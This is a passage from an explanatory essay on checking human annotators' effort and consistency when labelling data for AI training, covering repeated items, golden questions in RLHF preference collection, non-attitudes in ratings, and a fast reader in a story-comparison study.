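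That is plausible, but it doesn't prove the later labels were better, because these texts had no correct answers either. Agreement between annotators stayed low, at 0.32 the first time and 0.33 the second, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers also used the labels to teach AI models the task. Given 30 examples, one model scored 0.521 with the early labels and 0.536 with the late ones. The models were tested on texts that the same people had labelled in between, so the late labels may have had an advantage simply because they reflected the same habits. A group question session about the task, held after the first 30 texts, may also have caused some of the changes.

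Showing an annotator the same items early and late has two advantages over comparing different early and late items. The late items can't be harder, and the organiser doesn't need to know the right answers. But a changed label isn't necessarily a bad sign, because an annotator who learns something will change some of her labels.

A third round would help an organiser separate a lasting change of mind from a temporary lapse. Suppose the lawyer grades a memo on Monday morning, again late on a Friday and once more the following week, when she is fresh. If only the Friday grade differs, fatigue or boredom likely explains it. If the Friday and final grades match but differ from the first, she has probably changed her mind. One memo wouldn't be enough, since anyone can waver over a close case, but a pattern across twenty would be informative. The rounds would need to be far enough apart that she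 doesn't remember her earlier grades.

### Golden questions

Companies train chatbots partly on people's choices between two AI answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Often neither answer is clearly better. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) ask how a company can check and reward effort on such a task. They call known-answer items "golden questions".

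One of their models of an annotator resembles the model of disengaged readers in the German reading test. On each question, she pays attention with probability θ and otherwise picks at random. If a share *p* of attentive people would choose answer A, then

probability that she chooses A = θ*p* + (1 − θ) ÷ 2

On a question where attentive annotators choose A 99% of the time, an annotator who pays attention half the time and otherwise guesses between A and B chooses A 74.5% of the time. Where attentive annotators choose A half the time, she does too, so her choice can't be used to judge her effort. Golden questions therefore need answers on which nearly everyone agrees. Like the threat images shown to airport screeners, they should also be hard to tell from ordinary items.

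To find such questions, Liu and colleagues use a reward model, an AI system that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. They select the pairs for which its prediction is furthest from 50% and suggest that experts then review them. On most of six existing datasets, the model's predictions matched the human choice more than 90% of the time for the tenth of pairs with predictions furthest from 50%.

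The annotator receives a fixed payment, plus a bonus if her answers to the golden questions pass a test. Liu and colleagues assume that she adjusts her effort to the test. The more precisely the company measures her effort, the closer she can let it fall to the pass mark without losing the bonus, so some uncertainty about the result remains. They prove that in the worst case the variance of the result shrinks only in proportion to 1 ÷ √(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of golden questions. Going from 10 questions to 100 then reduces the variance by a factor of about 4.5. If her effort instead stayed constant at a level safely above the pass mark, the risk of failing through bad luck would shrink exponentially with *n*.

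The workers in Hata's experiment could see that 70% was enough and still got about 94% right. But their known-answer items were easy, such as the phrase "a very tall sailboat" next to a picture of a woman in a white dress, so trying less would have saved them little work. People may be more likely to do only the minimum when each item takes five minutes.

Liu and colleagues tested their questions on 90 people from Prolific, who chose the safer AI answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the basic pay. For half the participants, these two pairs also contained an instruction to select a particular answer, which turned them into ordinary attention checks.

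| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed both checks | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Golden questions separated good annotators from weaker ones slightly better than instructions did, with a gap of 11 points compared with 7. That difference is less than a third of a question per person, so with 45 people in each condition it could easily be chance. The researchers had also chosen the other seven pairs to have fairly clear answers so that they could measure accuracy. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people who pass golden questions also take care over pairs on which reasonable people disagree.

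### Ratings that may express no preference

An annotator may also pay full attention and have no preference to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) starts its argument from a finding by the political scientist Philip Converse. He reported in 1964 that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many people apparently had no opinion and gave an answer anyway. Political scientists call such an answer a non-attitude.

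Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is still worth recording, whereas a non-attitude contains no information about what the person values. Ratings can also go wrong when someone misunderstands the task, or when one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean kind. Repeating items can't reveal this difference in meaning, because each annotator may apply her own interpretation consistently.

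Some people in an existing dataset had rated nearly identical exchanges with a chatbot more than once. In 136 of 683 such comparisons, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In 44 of these, the exchanges were exactly the same. One person rated the chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 and then 54.

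The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, largely by judging whether the exchange gave people anything to have a preference about. The classification therefore doesn't show what the annotators were thinking. The person who rated the greeting may have had no view of it, or may have dragged the slider anywhere to get to the next item.

Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistent ratings also come from people who pass attention checks and who rate clear-cut items consistently. The second point is stronger, because someone who gives consistent ratings to clearly good and bad answers but not to a greeting was at least working on some of the task. But effort can vary from item to item, as it did among the students who guessed on some test questions and worked on others, and an annotator may reasonably decide that a greeting isn't worth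 her time.

A company that trains AI on the ratings needs different remedies for disengagement and for a real lack of preference. A bonus or a break may help an annotator who has stopped trying, but it can't give her a preference she doesn't have. If she has none, an option to answer "no preference" could help.

Removing inconsistent people can bias the results. In a second dataset, in which people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, more consistent people gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Leaving out the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But part of the link could be an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't differ from herself by 15 points. Severe raters will therefore look consistent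 whether or not they read the requests, and keeping only consistent people might select for severity.

### A reader who took 108 seconds

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) raises the same problem for a single annotator. Seven students each compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories of about 500 words. For each pair, they chose the better story overall and on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and couldn't declare a tie. They agreed on 54% of choices, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

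The students' median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers noticed that the fastest student was an outlier but chose to keep that student's data.

They point out that this student was an English major and a professional reader. But the student's median time per pair was 108 seconds, and the two stories in a pair averaged about 1,070 words together. Reading both in full in that time requires almost 600 words per minute, more than twice the speed at which most adults read, even if the six choices took no time. A trained reader may get a useful impression that quickly, but probably by skimming.

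The student also worked at a steady pace. This makes growing fatigue less likely, but someone who skims every pair also works at a steady pace.

The third reason sounds more rigorous. When the researchers removed this student's choices, the results moved by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the question, compared with up to 4.1 points for other students. But removing someone who chose at random would have had just as little effect. Across all seven students, 55.2% of overall choices favoured the story from the model trained to reason step by step. If one of the seven had tossed a coin each time, the average without that person would be

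(7 × 55.2 − 50) ÷ 6 = 56.1%

a change of less than one point. The student whose removal changed the result most had chosen the reasoning model's story 80% of the time. This test identifies people with unusual preferences, and a coin tosser would pass it easily.

The researchers also give evidence that the group wasn't answering at random. For six of the seven students, the overall choice matched at least one of the five qualities much more often than chance. That rules out random clicking on each question, but a student who picked a favourite after two paragraphs and chose it on most questions would also look consistent. All seven agreed on three pairs where, according to the researchers, the difference in quality was clear. Seven students tossing coins would all agree on about one of the 60 pairs, so three is only weak evidence. It would be more useful to know how often the fastest student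 sided with the other six when those six agreed.

Three of the seven students said afterwards that they had felt tired. One thought this would have changed their choices, and two said "maybe". A second paper on the same students, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models? Depends on Who's Judging* (2026), is more cautious. It accepts that the checks don't rule out poor work, and that indifferent students may have had to invent a preference.

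The fastest student may well have worked properly, and speed alone doesn't justify excluding anyone. But the reasons for keeping the data would apply whether or not the student had worked properly. The researchers could have learned more by showing each student a few pairs twice, with the stories on opposite sides the second time. A student who chooses the same story both times probably has a preference, but one who keeps choosing the left-hand side probably doesn't. A question about how each story ended would have shown whether the student had read to the end.

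### What a passed item proves

Passing a few golden questions, whose answers the organiser already knows, may not show that a worker's other verdicts are sound. Hata and colleagues, however, suggest that the organiser can use fewer golden questions once a worker has proved reliable. They found that, among people who completed 200 or more tasks, a worker's accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks to within 3.4 percentage points on average.

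Such predictions work when the ordinary items resemble the ones with known answers. Golden questions for preference data differ from ordinary items by design, because the organiser picks the pairs in which one answer is most obviously better. These pairs also take an annotator the least work to judge.

In an invented example, 80% of annotators read both answers carefully and 20% skim them. Careful annotators get 98% of golden questions right and skimmers get 95%, because even a skimmer can recognise an answer that explains how to smuggle weapons. A careful annotator has a 96% chance of passing two golden questions, and a skimmer has a 90% chance. Passing both therefore raises the probability that an annotator is careful from 80% to only 81%. On an ordinary pair, where one answer contains a subtle factual error, the skimmer may do no better than chance.

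Harder known-answer items are more informative. If careful annotators find a subtle error 80% of the time and skimmers choose correctly 50% of the time, passing two such items raises the probability that an annotator is careful from about 80% to 91%. However, requiring annotators to pass both would exclude 36% of the careful ones.

Even hard items can't show what someone did on a question that has no correct answer. If the lawyer finds a false citation that the organiser planted in one memo, she evidently checked that citation. When she is then asked which of two accurate memos is more persuasive, she may compare them paragraph by paragraph, pick the first one, or read both carefully and find that she has no preference. Her catching the false citation earlier is equally consistent with all three.
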